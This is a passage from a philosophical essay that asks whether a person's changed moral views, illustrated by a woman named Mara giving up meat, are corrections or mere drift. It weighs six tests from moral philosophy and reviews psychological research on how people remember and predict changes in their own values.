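Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. To appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of obtuseness, the adviser would have to take on such different personalities that she would have none of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He suggests that a theory could require a person to know everything she is *capable* of knowing. The adviser would then be more recognisable, but if Mara could not imagine an animal's fear, she would escape one charge of error simply because of that limitation.

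David Sobel raised further difficulties in 1994, which crazy88 and the co-author summarise. A person may be able to judge some lives only by living them, and living one may leave her unable to experience another properly. To avoid this, the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But a life may seem very different in memory from how it seemed when she lived it, and the procedure might drive her mad. If she stayed sane, she might find her ordinary self so limited by comparison that she thought that self would be better off dead. Sobel also pointed out that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a series of idealised selves, who may give conflicting advice. This is especially awkward for Mara, because she could end up asking the same question about the two advisers that she asked about her two actual selves.

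A fixed set of facts may not determine what an informed person would want. J. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts affect people differently depending on how people represent those facts to themselves. Mara could learn how many chickens die in a shed from a table of figures or from a film, and neither is obviously the correct way.

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that values depend on attitudes should consult improved attitudes at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, reports his comparison with a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If its reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to improve. According to Enoch, subjectivists who idealise are either tracking an independent truth after all or have no good reason to move away from actual desires.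 (He exempts those who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value.)

Sobel defends idealisation here, despite his own earlier objections. He answers that information shows people what their options are really like. Experts who want to know which ice cream someone likes best might cleanse her palate between tastings and vary the order of the flavours, without supposing that any flavour is best apart from what she likes. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's answer seems right, and it justifies telling Mara what happens on farms, but it does not justify also making her calmer, kinder or more consistent, as many idealising theories do. As Carlsmith remarks, the facts do not give us a reason to trust calm judgements more than heated ones.

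The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives a blunter reason for looking beyond present attitudes: if whatever a person approves of is right for her, she is already as morally discerning as she can be and has nothing to gain from reflection. This explains why subjectivists would want a higher standard, but it doesn't answer Enoch's question of whether they are entitled to one.

### Coherence

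On the coherence test, a change is a correction if the person's moral views fit together better afterwards than before. Someone who adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit each other reaches what the philosopher John Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. If two of Mara's beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, and even a subjectivist can admit that Mara cannot live by both.

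Mara clearly passes in the history with the argument, because her principle about cruelty conflicted with her treatment of pigs. She does not pass in the history with new facts, because her views at 30 were consistent with what she then believed about farms. In the histories with her friends or the drug, she may pass by luck. If she already condemned cruelty to dogs because they feel pain, her new verdict on meat fits that principle better than her old one, whatever caused the change. In the reversed case, a vegetarian Mara who has always accepted the deaths of field mice becomes more coherent when she accepts the deaths of pigs.

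A person can usually remove an inconsistency in more than one way. Carlsmith's Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He could give up any of these three beliefs. Mara, too, could have made her views consistent by deciding that it was fine to hurt dogs.

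In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he is doing wrong by helping his friend Jim escape from slavery, but he sympathizes with Jim too much to turn him in. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the episode in 1974 to discuss conflicts between sympathy and a bad morality. If Huck had hardened himself until his feelings agreed with his principles, he would have become more coherent but a much worse person, so a gain in coherence is not enough to show that a change in values is a correction.

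Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that Huck should have revised his principles instead. But then they need to say how much weight a person should give to a strong feeling about one case, and how much to a simple general principle. Carlsmith discusses the suggestion that we copy whatever balance works in science. He asks why a method that succeeds where there is an independent truth should govern a subject where, according to the subjectivist, there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that descriptions of reflective equilibrium are so vague that it can be hard to tell whether anyone has applied it competently.

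### The earlier self's approval

Mara might instead ask whether, at 30, she would have approved of how she later changed her mind. For this test to be fair, she has to imagine describing the process to her younger self without revealing the result. If the younger Mara knew the result, she would be tempted to approve only of processes that confirmed what she already thought.

The test is attractive because it connects a later standard to something the person already cared about. Most people want to lose a view if it depends on a factual mistake or a bad argument, and if Mara was like them at 30, she passes in the first two histories. The influence of friends is less clear, because she might have regarded it as mere conformity, like the childhood influences that Yudkowsky's Bob rejects, or she might have hoped to learn from people she admired. She would probably have rejected the drug, unless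 she already suspected that something was wrong with her feelings. These answers stay the same if she starts as a vegetarian, because the test hides the result.

Testing whether the earlier self would have approved of how her values changed fails for people with bad standards of inquiry. Someone whose parents taught her that doubt is a sin may come to reject their cruel religious views after reading widely and listening to people those views had hurt. She would have disapproved of both beforehand, but that is a poor reason to deny that she learned something.

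A second difficulty is that the test doesn't specify how much of the process to describe. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether to read it. She may well approve of changing her mind through novels, but she will probably not approve of doing so through this novel, which would make her stop caring about others. The first description leaves out what worries her, while the second reveals the result.

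It also seems somewhat arbitrary to let a person's views on *how* to change her mind overrule all her other views. In Carlsmith's example, Harriet has a sadistic wish that a colleague will fail, and also wishes she did not have it. Most of us side with the second wish because we think sadism is bad. If she had a kind impulse and wished to be rid of it, we would side with the impulse. Similarly, a person who learned that her favourite method of reflection would make her give up something precious could reasonably doubt the method.

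To ask an improved younger Mara which processes to trust, we would first have to choose the improvements. Asking her to approve the process that improved her would be circular.

### An explanation that works in one direction

The philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that people can often compare two views by examining the move from one to the other, even when they have no neutral standard for judging each view separately. For a change to count as correction on this test, the later self must be able to explain the earlier view as a mistake in terms the earlier self could not honestly reject, and the earlier self must be unable to do the same for the later view.

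Taylor's model comes from the history of science. Followers of Aristotle thought that nothing moves unless something moves it, and they struggled to say what keeps a cannonball going after it leaves the cannon. Galileo's successors held that continued motion in a straight line needs no explanation, so they could explain both the cannonball's flight and the Aristotelians' trouble with it. The Aristotelians could not similarly explain why the new physics worked so well.

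A moral change can follow a similar pattern. In the eighteenth century, crowds watched as officials tortured a man to death for parricide. Taylor does not think that the spectators considered pain irrelevant. They believed that a crime disturbed a cosmic order and that a dreadful punishment helped to restore it, so the pain served a purpose. People who gave up the belief in that order were left with a reason against torture that their ancestors had also recognised, and with much less to set against it. (Taylor allows that other causes contributed to the change.)

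He thinks that a person can sometimes tell directly that her view has improved, from the way she reached the new one. For example, Joe resents Anne and assumes that nobody can love and resent the same person, so he is unsure whether he loves her. Once he sees that the two feelings are compatible, he is confident that he does. He trusts his new view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion, and he doesn't first need to compare it with his old view by some other measure.

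Bernard Williams called an explanation of a change in outlook *vindicatory* if it gives both those who held the earlier outlook and those who hold the later one reason to regard the change as an improvement. He doubted that the rise of liberalism meets this demanding condition, because liberals and defenders of the old order shared too few aims for the liberals to have won by common standards.

Mara passes when she learns the facts, since she can tell her younger self, who already cared about suffering, that she was wrong about how much of it there was. She also seems to pass in the history with the argument, because she had overlooked a case that her own principle covered. But her younger self might reply that she objected to hurting dogs partly because people owe something to their companions, and then each self could explain the other's view as a mistake. In the history with the friends,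 each Mara can say that the other just copied the people around her. In the history with the drug, the older Mara can say that she used to be numb, and the younger Mara can say that the drug is influencing her older self.

The results for the reversed case are consistent, because Taylor claims only that one position improves on another, and he expects that a third may later improve on the second. Mara could therefore understand more when the argument about dogs leads her to give up meat, and more again when the argument about field mice leads her to eat it again. Her final position would differ from her first because she would have thought about pigs, wheat and mice.

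Another of Taylor's examples shows how the test can go wrong. Pete shouts at his parents, treats his younger siblings arrogantly and resents everyone. Later he realises that he had vaguely assumed that the eldest child deserves more than the others, a principle he would never have defended. He drops it, behaves better and is confident that he has grown morally. But his parents were the first to describe his feelings this way, when they spoke to a social worker. If they really had treated him unfairly, he might have accepted their description because he was tired of fighting, and learned to call a justified complaint a confusion. His new account would explain his old behaviour just as well, and the younger Pete, who could only shout, would have had no rival explanation to offer.

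Taylor can answer that in this version Pete was not confused, so he did not clear up a confusion. That is true, but it means Pete needs to know whether his complaint was justified before he can tell what kind of step he took. The test is more convincing when someone can confirm the mistake separately, as Mara can by checking what happens on farms.

### Further reflection

A new view passes this test if it would survive all further information, argument and reflection. On the theory in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994), survival would be more than a good sign that the view is correct. Smith holds that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, which means having all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that reasoning has made as coherent and unified as possible. He also thinks that all fully rational people would end up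 with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If he is right, fully rational people would all give Mara the same answer about meat, whether they started from her view at 30 or at 50.

She cannot carry out the test in full. If she changed her view after reading about farms, she can expect to keep the new one, provided she has nothing important left to learn. She may give up her conclusion about pigs once she considers the field mice. If she got her view from her friends, she might drop it as soon as she examined it, or she might find good reasons for it that she had ignored at 30. For the drug, the result could depend on whether she starts reflecting before or after she takes it. The reversed case has the same uncertainties, and if Smith is right about convergence, the original and the reversed Mara cannot both pass.

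There is weak evidence against convergence. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that white Americans in the South were more willing than those in the North to approve of certain kinds of violence, such as a harsh response to an insult. They trace this to a culture of honour that settlers brought from herding societies, where a reputation for retaliation protected a family's cattle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich consider this a plausible example of a disagreement that would persist under ideal conditions. They make the claim tentatively, and a critic can reply that neither Northerners nor Southerners have yet reflected systematically enough.

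Carlsmith's main concern is a single person whose idealised selves diverge. Much of what people come to value depends on luck. In one of his examples, someone meets Suzy, who admires the Stoics and is about to start a medical job. The person moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes friends with libertarians. A fully informed person would eventually read every book, but the order might still affect the values he ended up with.

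He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. The patterns are probably not conscious, and this "galaxy Joe" cannot explain their appeal in terms ordinary Joe would understand. Ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe says that would be a terrible mistake. Ordinary Joe would agree if he went through the improvements that produced galaxy Joe, so by this test he should choose the light. He may still suspect that those improvements turned him into a stranger.

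If the idealised selves differ, Carlsmith suggests that they may differ less than one fears, or may still agree on enough to be useful. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to devote the world's resources to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake even if they disagreed about nearly everything else. Where they do disagree, he prefers to treat them as advisers, and he thinks that a person has to choose how far to listen to them. Even their agreement would not bind him, and he could reject his idealised self if he discovered that it was a monster.

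By this test, Mara was mistaken at 30 about anything on which all her plausible improved selves oppose her earlier view. If half of them eat meat, the test is inconclusive. Carlsmith would then let her choose, but a choice that creates her values cannot also show that she used to be wrong. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, applies this test to humanity by having an artificial intelligence work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together.

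A view's survival may also be a sign that it has trapped the person who holds it. Carlsmith describes a machine so blissful that its users come to regard time in it as the highest good. No later argument changes their minds, because they have felt the bliss and consider everyone else ignorant. They could be right, but they would look the same if they were addicts who endorsed their addiction. The same problem can arise without a machine, as with the stable but mistaken moral views that Egan discusses.

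### Influences unconnected with a view's merits

The last test concerns the causes of the old and new views. If the best explanation of why someone holds a view is an influence that would have produced it whether or not there were good reasons for it, then her holding it is no evidence for it. Philosophers call this a *debunking* explanation. A change passes the test if only the old view has such an explanation, and fails if only the new one does. If both do, the test is inconclusive.

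When Mara reads about farms or thinks about dogs and pigs, she responds to considerations that bear on whether eating meat is wrong. Her old view depended on an error or an oversight, perhaps helped by self-interest, so she passes the test. Her new friends would presumably have made her more comfortable with meat if they had all been keen on barbecues, as happens in the reversed case. This suggests that her company determines her verdict whichever way the reasons point. But if she ate meat at 30 only because her family did, the same explanation debunks her old view, and the test favours neither. The drug would also have worked whatever the merits of vegetarianism, so Mara fails in that history unless her old view has no better source.

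A debunking explanation removes one reason to trust a view, but that isn't enough to reject the view, because there may be other reasons to hold it. Most people who condemn slavery learned to do so as children, and many of them would probably have accepted it had they grown up in ancient Athens, yet they can easily find other reasons to condemn it. If one of them came to approve of slavery after studying a clever but unsound defence of it, the change would not be a correction, even though she reached her new view through study and learned her old one as a child.

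Carlsmith considers a more precise version, on which persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its message. This test would flag an orator who could convince his audience of anything. However, most people would also have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and few think they were brainwashed into loving their own. The test also fails to flag the egoist novel, which works because of what it says.

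A deeper difficulty is that one needs some idea of a view's merits to decide which influences are unrelated to them. A drug that makes Mara more sensitive to animal suffering may help her notice a reason if that suffering matters, but it distorts her judgement if it does not. Similarly, a critic might dismiss the culture of honour as a relic of cattle herding, while someone who believes that a person should defend his reputation could say that herders had unusually good opportunities to learn this.

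### By whose standards

In a set of notes on value change, Catherine Brewer asks how she could know whether a change in her values was good, and adds, "By whose lights?" She thinks the change will in some sense be good, but is not sure she would wave a wand to become the person she will be afterwards. Her hesitation is reasonable, because Mara at 30 judges any change by the standards she has then, and by 50 the change may have altered those standards.

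A person's later approval of a change in their values is very weak evidence that the change was a correction, since, as Carlsmith points out, brainwashing could also produce that approval. Deferring to a better judge does not help much. Carlsmith tries defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would want after thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking each step, but then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking.

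One of his commenters proposes that people improve themselves in small steps, endorsing each one before taking the next. Brewer likewise thinks slow change is generally better than fast. Small steps give Mara more chances to notice that something has gone wrong, but they do not prevent the drift that worried Toby Ord.

Two of the six tests mostly repeat this circularity. The test of the earlier self's approval lets Mara at 30 decide which processes count as improvements, and the result of further reflection may depend on which Mara starts reflecting. Coherence is only slightly better, because each self can make her views consistent by giving up whatever she values least.

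New facts reduce the problem, because how much a pig suffers does not depend on Mara's moral standards at either age. She still has to decide how much the suffering matters, and the example of the vegetarian whose two mistakes cancelled out shows that she can get this wrong. Looking for debunking causes also helps, because she can check facts such as whether she took the drug before her view began to change. But it cannot give her a neutral account of which causes count as distortions.

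Taylor's test comes closest to avoiding circularity, because the older Mara has to justify herself to the younger one on grounds that both accept. But two selves can share a prejudice, and an explanation that satisfies both will leave it unchallenged. If the drug gave Mara entirely new standards, she may also have no shared grounds on which to persuade her younger self, even if her new view is right.

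The table applies the six tests to the original histories, assuming that in each of them Mara condemned cruelty to dogs because dogs feel pain. The reversed case gives the same results if the vegetarian Mara had always accepted the deaths of field mice.

| Test | She learned new facts | She followed an argument | She changed her company | She took a drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
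| Coherence | Fails, as her views already fitted her beliefs about farms | Passes | Passes by luck | Passes by luck |
| The earlier self's approval | Passes if she wanted to lose factual mistakes | Passes if she wanted to follow good arguments | Depends on whether she wanted to learn from friends | Fails, unless she already distrusted her feelings |
| An explanation in one direction | Passes | Passes, unless she had another reason to treat dogs differently | Fails | Fails |
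| Further reflection | Likely to pass if she has little left to learn | Uncertain, as she has not considered the mice | Uncertain | May depend on whether reflection starts before or after the drug |
| Influences unconnected with merits | Passes | Passes | Fails, or no verdict if she had copied her family | Fails, or no verdict if her old view had no better source |

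## How well people judge changes in their own values

To apply most of the tests in the last section, Mara has to know what she thought at 30 and what changed her mind. Unless she kept a diary, she may have little evidence except her memory and a feeling that she sees things more clearly now. Psychologists have found that people misjudge how much they change, and sometimes why they hold their views. Psychologists cannot use the same methods to find out which changes were corrections, because they would first have to know which moral views are right.

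### Remembering an earlier view

Wood (1982) notes in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory* that people tend to recall their earlier attitudes as similar to their current ones. She links this to the idea that people often have no direct access to their attitudes and have to infer them from outward cues. If so, Mara may be working out what she thought at 30 partly from what she thinks at 50. She might remember always feeling uneasy at the butcher's, even though she felt no unease at the time.

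A memory like that would make two of the tests too easy to pass. When Mara asks whether her younger self would have approved of how she changed, or would have accepted her explanation of the old mistake, she imagines a 30-year-old who already half agrees with her. If she had instead gone from vegetarianism to eating meat, she might equally remember doubting vegetarianism.

### Defending an answer one never gave

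People can lose track of how they answered a moral question within minutes. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people in a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Each rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). For 81 participants, the statements were general principles, for instance about whether an act that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The other 79 rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

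The clipboard secretly reversed the meaning of some of the participants' answers. Some statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip that covered opposite statements. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and came off the page. Someone who had given an 8 to banning surveillance would now find her 8 next to a statement in favour of surveillance. The experimenter then asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which had been reversed.

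Participants noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed news issues at the time, and a few later said they had felt something was wrong. Altogether, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and they unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. Even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9, almost a third of the reversals went unnoticed. Participants who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

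Perhaps some participants noticed the reversal but were too polite to say so. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants that nobody would judge their opinions and asking them several times afterwards whether anything had seemed odd. Participants had a sensible reason to trust the page, since the marks on it were their own, but that doesn't explain where they got their arguments for the reversed answer. Those arguments can hardly have been their reasons for their original answer.

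A survey rating is also very different from a conviction that someone lives by. If Mara had refused bacon for years, she would surely notice a sheet that recorded her as approving of it. The experiment casts more doubt on her account of how she came to her view. She might sincerely say that the argument about dogs and pigs persuaded her, when her friends had changed her mind and she picked up the argument later. She would then be applying the tests to a false account of how her view changed.

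Defending a view may also strengthen it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) write in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated the basic effect in various domains, and that people sometimes come to like an option more after being tricked into thinking they chose it. Hall and colleagues suggest that some of their participants might have kept their new moral opinions if nobody had explained the trick, but they did not test this.

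### Predicting one's own change

People make a different mistake when they look ahead. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argues that people of all ages believe they have changed a lot but will change little from now on. Its study of values had 2,717 participants aged 18 to 68, recruited through a television show's website. Participants rated how important ten basic values, such as security and success, were to them. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years.

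Quoidbach and colleagues compared predictions and memories of change over the same decade of life. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. The people looking ahead predicted less change than the people looking back reported. The gap narrowed with age but remained among participants aged 50 and over.

The obvious objection is that the older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complains that the study relies on memories where it needs data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this for personality, which they had studied in 7,519 other people. They took data from a separate survey in which 3,808 adults had completed a personality test twice, about ten years apart. To compare the groups, they used a coefficient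 that is higher when two sets of scores agree more closely, so a lower number means more change:

| Comparison of personality scores | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Measured twice, about ten years apart | 0.52 |
| Now, and as people remembered themselves ten years ago | 0.51 |
| Now, and as people expected to be in ten years | 0.65 |

People's memories implied about the right amount of change, while the predictions implied too little. This is good evidence that the error was in the predictions, though the groups took different tests. Memories could also be accurate about the total amount of change even if individuals misremembered how they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues didn't make this comparison for values. If people remember their old values as closer to their present ones than they were, as Wood's remark suggests, the study of values would understate the illusion.

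Another objection is that predicting no change can be reasonable even for someone who expects to change. The journalist David Berreby reports this argument from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose a person has five favourite things, and each has a 30% chance of being different in ten years. Her best prediction about each is that it will stay the same, but the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Likewise, if Mara expects her concern for security to shift but doesn't know in which direction, her present rating may be her best guess.

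Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They asked another 1,163 adults how much they had changed "as a person" over the last ten years, or how much they would change over the next ten. Again, those looking ahead predicted less change than those looking back remembered. Berreby accepts that the personality study compares like with like. But nobody in the values study answered such a general question, so Ellenberg's objection still has some force there.

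People may also know roughly how personalities develop. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality* reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected neither trait to change further. Their answers fit earlier research, which found that openness rises until adolescence and then levels off until old age. This could explain why a 25-year-old reports more change in her past than she expects in her future. It is a weaker explanation of what Quoidbach and colleagues found, since they compared predicted and reported change over the same decade of life.

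Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, compared people's beliefs about change with measurements instead of memories. They asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and participants rated the five main personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else on the list. But in eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries, average personality traits changed about as much as things like life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. The participants were judging people in general, so they might still have predicted their own lives well.

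The case that people underestimate change is therefore fairly strong for personality and weaker for values. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* makes the more cautious claim that how people think their values change can differ substantially from how they actually change.

### Expecting others to come round

In *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) asked 254 Americans for their views on nine topics, including abortion, climate change and soft drinks, and how popular they expected those views to become. On every topic, most participants expected opinion to move their way, with majorities ranging from 64% to 91%. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91% thought that more Americans would agree with them in 20 years, compared with 47% of those who wanted it to be harder to get.

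In a second study, 602 people estimated support for Donald Trump among those taking the survey. His supporters estimated 49% and expected 57% a year later, while his detractors estimated 37% and expected 29%, so at most one group could have been right about the direction of change. These results suggest that people on either side of a dispute tend to expect others to agree with them eventually, as Yudkowsky's Bob and Sally do, which makes this expectation poor evidence that others will.

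Rogers and colleagues think people expect this because they believe their own view is accurate and others have yet to discover it. To test this, they asked 277 participants to write down why a sensible person might prefer either the type of phone they preferred themselves or the other type. In the first group, 85% expected their preferred type to be the more popular in five years, compared with 70% in the second. The first group also rated the choice between phones as more objective. But considering the other side may have made the second group less confident regardless of how objective they thought the choice was.

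Rogers and colleagues asked participants how other people's views would change but did not ask about their own, so it is only a guess that Mara would expect her later views to be a fuller version of her current ones.

### The true self

When people approve of a change in someone, they are more inclined to think it brought out who the person really was. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported this in 2014. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), Lee and Feldman repeated two of the 2014 studies with 803 Americans, following a plan that reviewers had approved before data collection began.

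In the first study, participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a morally neutral way. They said whether each change came from the person's "true self", the deepest part of her being, or from a "surface self" learned from others. On average, they attributed 2.7 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.1 of the four bad ones and 1.5 of the four neutral ones. In a story about alcoholism, 65% attributed the good change to the true self, and 35% did so for the bad one. But in a story about a boss, more participants attributed the bad change to the true self (59%) than the good one (44%).

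The second study is closer to Mara's problem, because people disagree about which of the changes were good. Four of the changes were towards liberal views, such as from denying global warming to supporting the environment, and four towards conservative ones, such as from atheism to religion. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far the person's true self had emerged:

| Participants | Changes towards liberal views | Changes towards conservative views |
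|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.6 | 6.6 |

Some items fit their labels badly. For example, one "liberal" change was from greed to generosity, which conservatives presumably also welcome. Each group was still more inclined to see changes towards its own side as reflecting the true self, and the effect was much larger than in the original study of 201 people. The general belief that the true self is good also seems to be widespread. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* reports it in several cultures and even among misanthropes.

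On Yudkowsky's account, a moral correction brings out what a person's morality had implied all along. Mara may naturally feel that this happened when she gave up meat, but she should be cautious about that feeling. If she judges herself as Lee and Feldman's participants judged others, she would be inclined to feel the same about any change she now approves of, including one that a drug produced. The feeling could still be accurate. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about which changes revealed a true self, but that does not show who was right, or whether people have a true self at all.

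### Looking back at 50

Mara's feeling that she has improved is weaker evidence the more often she would have it without improving. Suppose she would feel wiser after 95% of changes that corrected a mistake in her values and after 90% of changes that introduced one. If she initially thought the two equally likely, feeling wiser should raise her confidence that she had corrected a mistake only from 50% to about 51%. The 95% and 90% are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates.

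None of this is a reason for her to go back to eating meat, because at 30 she was just as capable of misremembering her past and inventing reasons for her opinions. The studies weaken the support her feelings give to either view, but they don't affect her other evidence.

Her best remedy is to find evidence that does not depend on her memory. Old letters may record what she said about meat at 30, and shopping receipts may show when she stopped buying it. If she stopped in March and first heard the argument about dogs and pigs in June, that argument did not change her mind, even if it explains her view well now. She could also ask a friend from those years, preferably one who still eats meat and would not flatter her. What she finds may show that a different one of the four histories fits her case.

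### Looking ahead at 30

At 30, Mara probably feels that her main values are settled. She should trust that feeling less than what 50-year-olds report about how much they have changed, since older people's memories of their own change were roughly accurate in the one case that Quoidbach and colleagues could check. This advice is better supported for her personality than for her moral views. It also concerns only how much she will change, so it gives her no reason to think that her view of meat in particular will change.

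A person may be too quick to judge which changes in her values would be growth. Suppose one forecaster tells her that by 50 she will give much more to charity, and another tells her that she will stop giving altogether. If she admires generosity, she'll be tempted to say that the first change would make her more herself and that she would lose herself in the second. She might be right, but neither forecaster has told her what would cause the change.

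## Whether a predicted change of mind is a reason now

The philosopher Thomas Nagel describes a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Nagel sees two ways for him to respond. If he is sure enough that his future values are worthless, he can refuse to let them influence him now. Or he can treat both sets of values as preferences, under the higher principle "Live in the life-style of your choice". He would then have to be prudent enough to keep a respectable middle age open to him.

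### Convictions and preferences

Parfit uses this example, like that of the Venice fund, against the theory that a person should try to fulfil the desires of his whole life. On that theory, the young man must give his future values the same weight as his present ones. If he wants to sign a radical petition that could embarrass him when he is middle-aged and conservative, he must weigh that embarrassment against the good the petition might do. He may give the embarrassment less weight because he might never become conservative, but not because he finds conservatism contemptible.

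Parfit objects that this treats convictions as mere preferences. A man who likes hot curry and expects to prefer mild curry later can give weight to both tastes. But if the young man believes that some values are better justified than others, and that status is worth very little, he cannot regard his later view as an equally good guide. Parfit compares this with belief in general. A person can honestly say "Eating meat is permissible, but one day I may cease to believe it", but not "Eating meat is permissible, but I do not now believe that it is". So a person must give priority to the values she now believes better justified. Parfit calls giving equal weight to values one thinks worthless "clearly irrational" and says it may be logically impossible.

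He thinks moral beliefs make the point clearest. Suppose Mara, at 30, believes the forecaster who says that at 50 she will think eating meat is wrong. If she gave the two views equal weight, she might eat meat on alternate days. That would be a fair way for two people with different tastes to share a kitchen, but neither the younger nor the older Mara thinks the day of the week affects whether eating meat is wrong.

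According to Nagel, a young man who dismisses his future values is appealing to values he considers valid at all times. Parfit agrees, but points out that the best the young man can do is act on the values he *now believes* to be valid at all times. In twenty years he will follow the same rule and act on the opposite values, so the rule cannot show which of his two selves is right.

Nor does Parfit's argument allow the young man to ignore how the older man will feel. If he will be miserable without savings, the young man can count that misery as a reason to save without agreeing that wealth is worth admiring. (How to share money and time between selves when neither is mistaken is a further question.)

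Subjectivists find it harder to separate convictions from preferences, because they think both get their authority from a person's attitudes. They disagree about whether a person's future attitudes count now. David Sobel proposes that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to make it easier to get. This principle explains why a reckless hiker should keep away from the edge of a cliff even if he does not care about his future pain. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, objects that the principle also covers a man who will lose all his intellectual interests and live only to make money. The man does not think such a life illegitimate, but it does not attract him now, and it seems wrong to say that he must already start working on his fortune.

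Shemmer thinks future reasons sometimes count now, partly because people often fail to recognise what they already care about. If Nagel's young man cares more about security than he admits, he may have a reason to save. But that reason comes from a concern he already has, so it does not require him to give weight to values he really rejects.

### Expecting to grow wiser

Parfit thinks his rule still holds for a person who expects to grow wiser, even though she should apparently trust her future values more than her present ones. He argues that if she assumes she is always growing wiser, and can predict a particular change of mind, she has in effect already changed her mind. Suppose Mara at 30 is convinced that her moral views at 50 will be better justified than her present ones. When the forecaster tells her that at 50 she will think eating meat is wrong, she can conclude at once that this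 is the better justified view, so she no longer has a conflicting conviction to give priority to.

This answer is correct, but it also shows that the rule decides little. Under the rule, Mara must go by what she believes at the time, both before and after she hears the forecast, so she need not keep the view she held before it. The forecast may change her mind completely or not at all, depending on how good a judge she expects to be at 50, and she has to settle that question in some other way.

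Parfit's answer also assumes that she knows both that she will be wiser and what she will think. Suppose she is about to spend a year reading about farms and is confident that she will judge better afterwards, but has no idea what she will conclude. She has not changed her mind, even in effect, because she has no new view to adopt. She need not become less confident in her present view either, since the reading may confirm it. But she has a reason to put off decisions that are hard to undo, such as investing her pension in pig farming.

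Mara may instead know what she will think about a subject without knowing whether she will be wiser about it. By 50, she could be a better judge of money, other people and her own moods, but a worse judge of any cause her friends care deeply about.

She may also have good grounds to trust the verdict without knowing the reasons for it, and the claim that she has "in effect" changed her mind leaves this out. She believes that eating meat is wrong but cannot say whether it is wrong because of the animals' pain, their deaths or the damage that farms do. So she cannot tell whether she should also give up eggs, or whether she may eat a deer killed by a car.

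### Expecting to grow worse

Parfit also considers someone who expects to become less wise, so that the change in her ideals will be a corruption. On this assumption, she should give more weight to what she used to value. Parfit again sees no exception to his rule, because someone who assumes this still believes what she used to believe, even if she cares less about it. If Mara at 50 thinks her judgement has been declining since she was 30, she has in effect kept her old view of meat, even if the sight of ham now upsets her.

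The case of declining judgement is less useful in practice than the case of growing wiser. A person can look forward to wisdom she does not yet have, but someone whose judgement has declined may, like Parfit's poet, be unable to notice the decline. Parfit's description fits only a person who has lost her enthusiasm for an ideal but still believes in it.

If the corruption goes deeper, only the earlier self can guard against it. Nagel's young man could give his money to radical causes before he turns into someone who would rather keep it, but he may not have the authority to do so. *Deliberating for Our Far Future Selves* (2013) argues that deliberating on behalf of a far future self is warranted only when a person's reasons give her the right kind of authority across time. The young man's certainty that the older man will be wrong can hardly be enough, since the older man will be just as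 certain that the young man was wrong.

As a compromise, perhaps a person with no general reason to expect to improve or decline should weigh her past, present and future values equally. A sceptical argument seems to support this, since it looks arrogant for a young man to assume that he is more likely to be right now than in twenty years.

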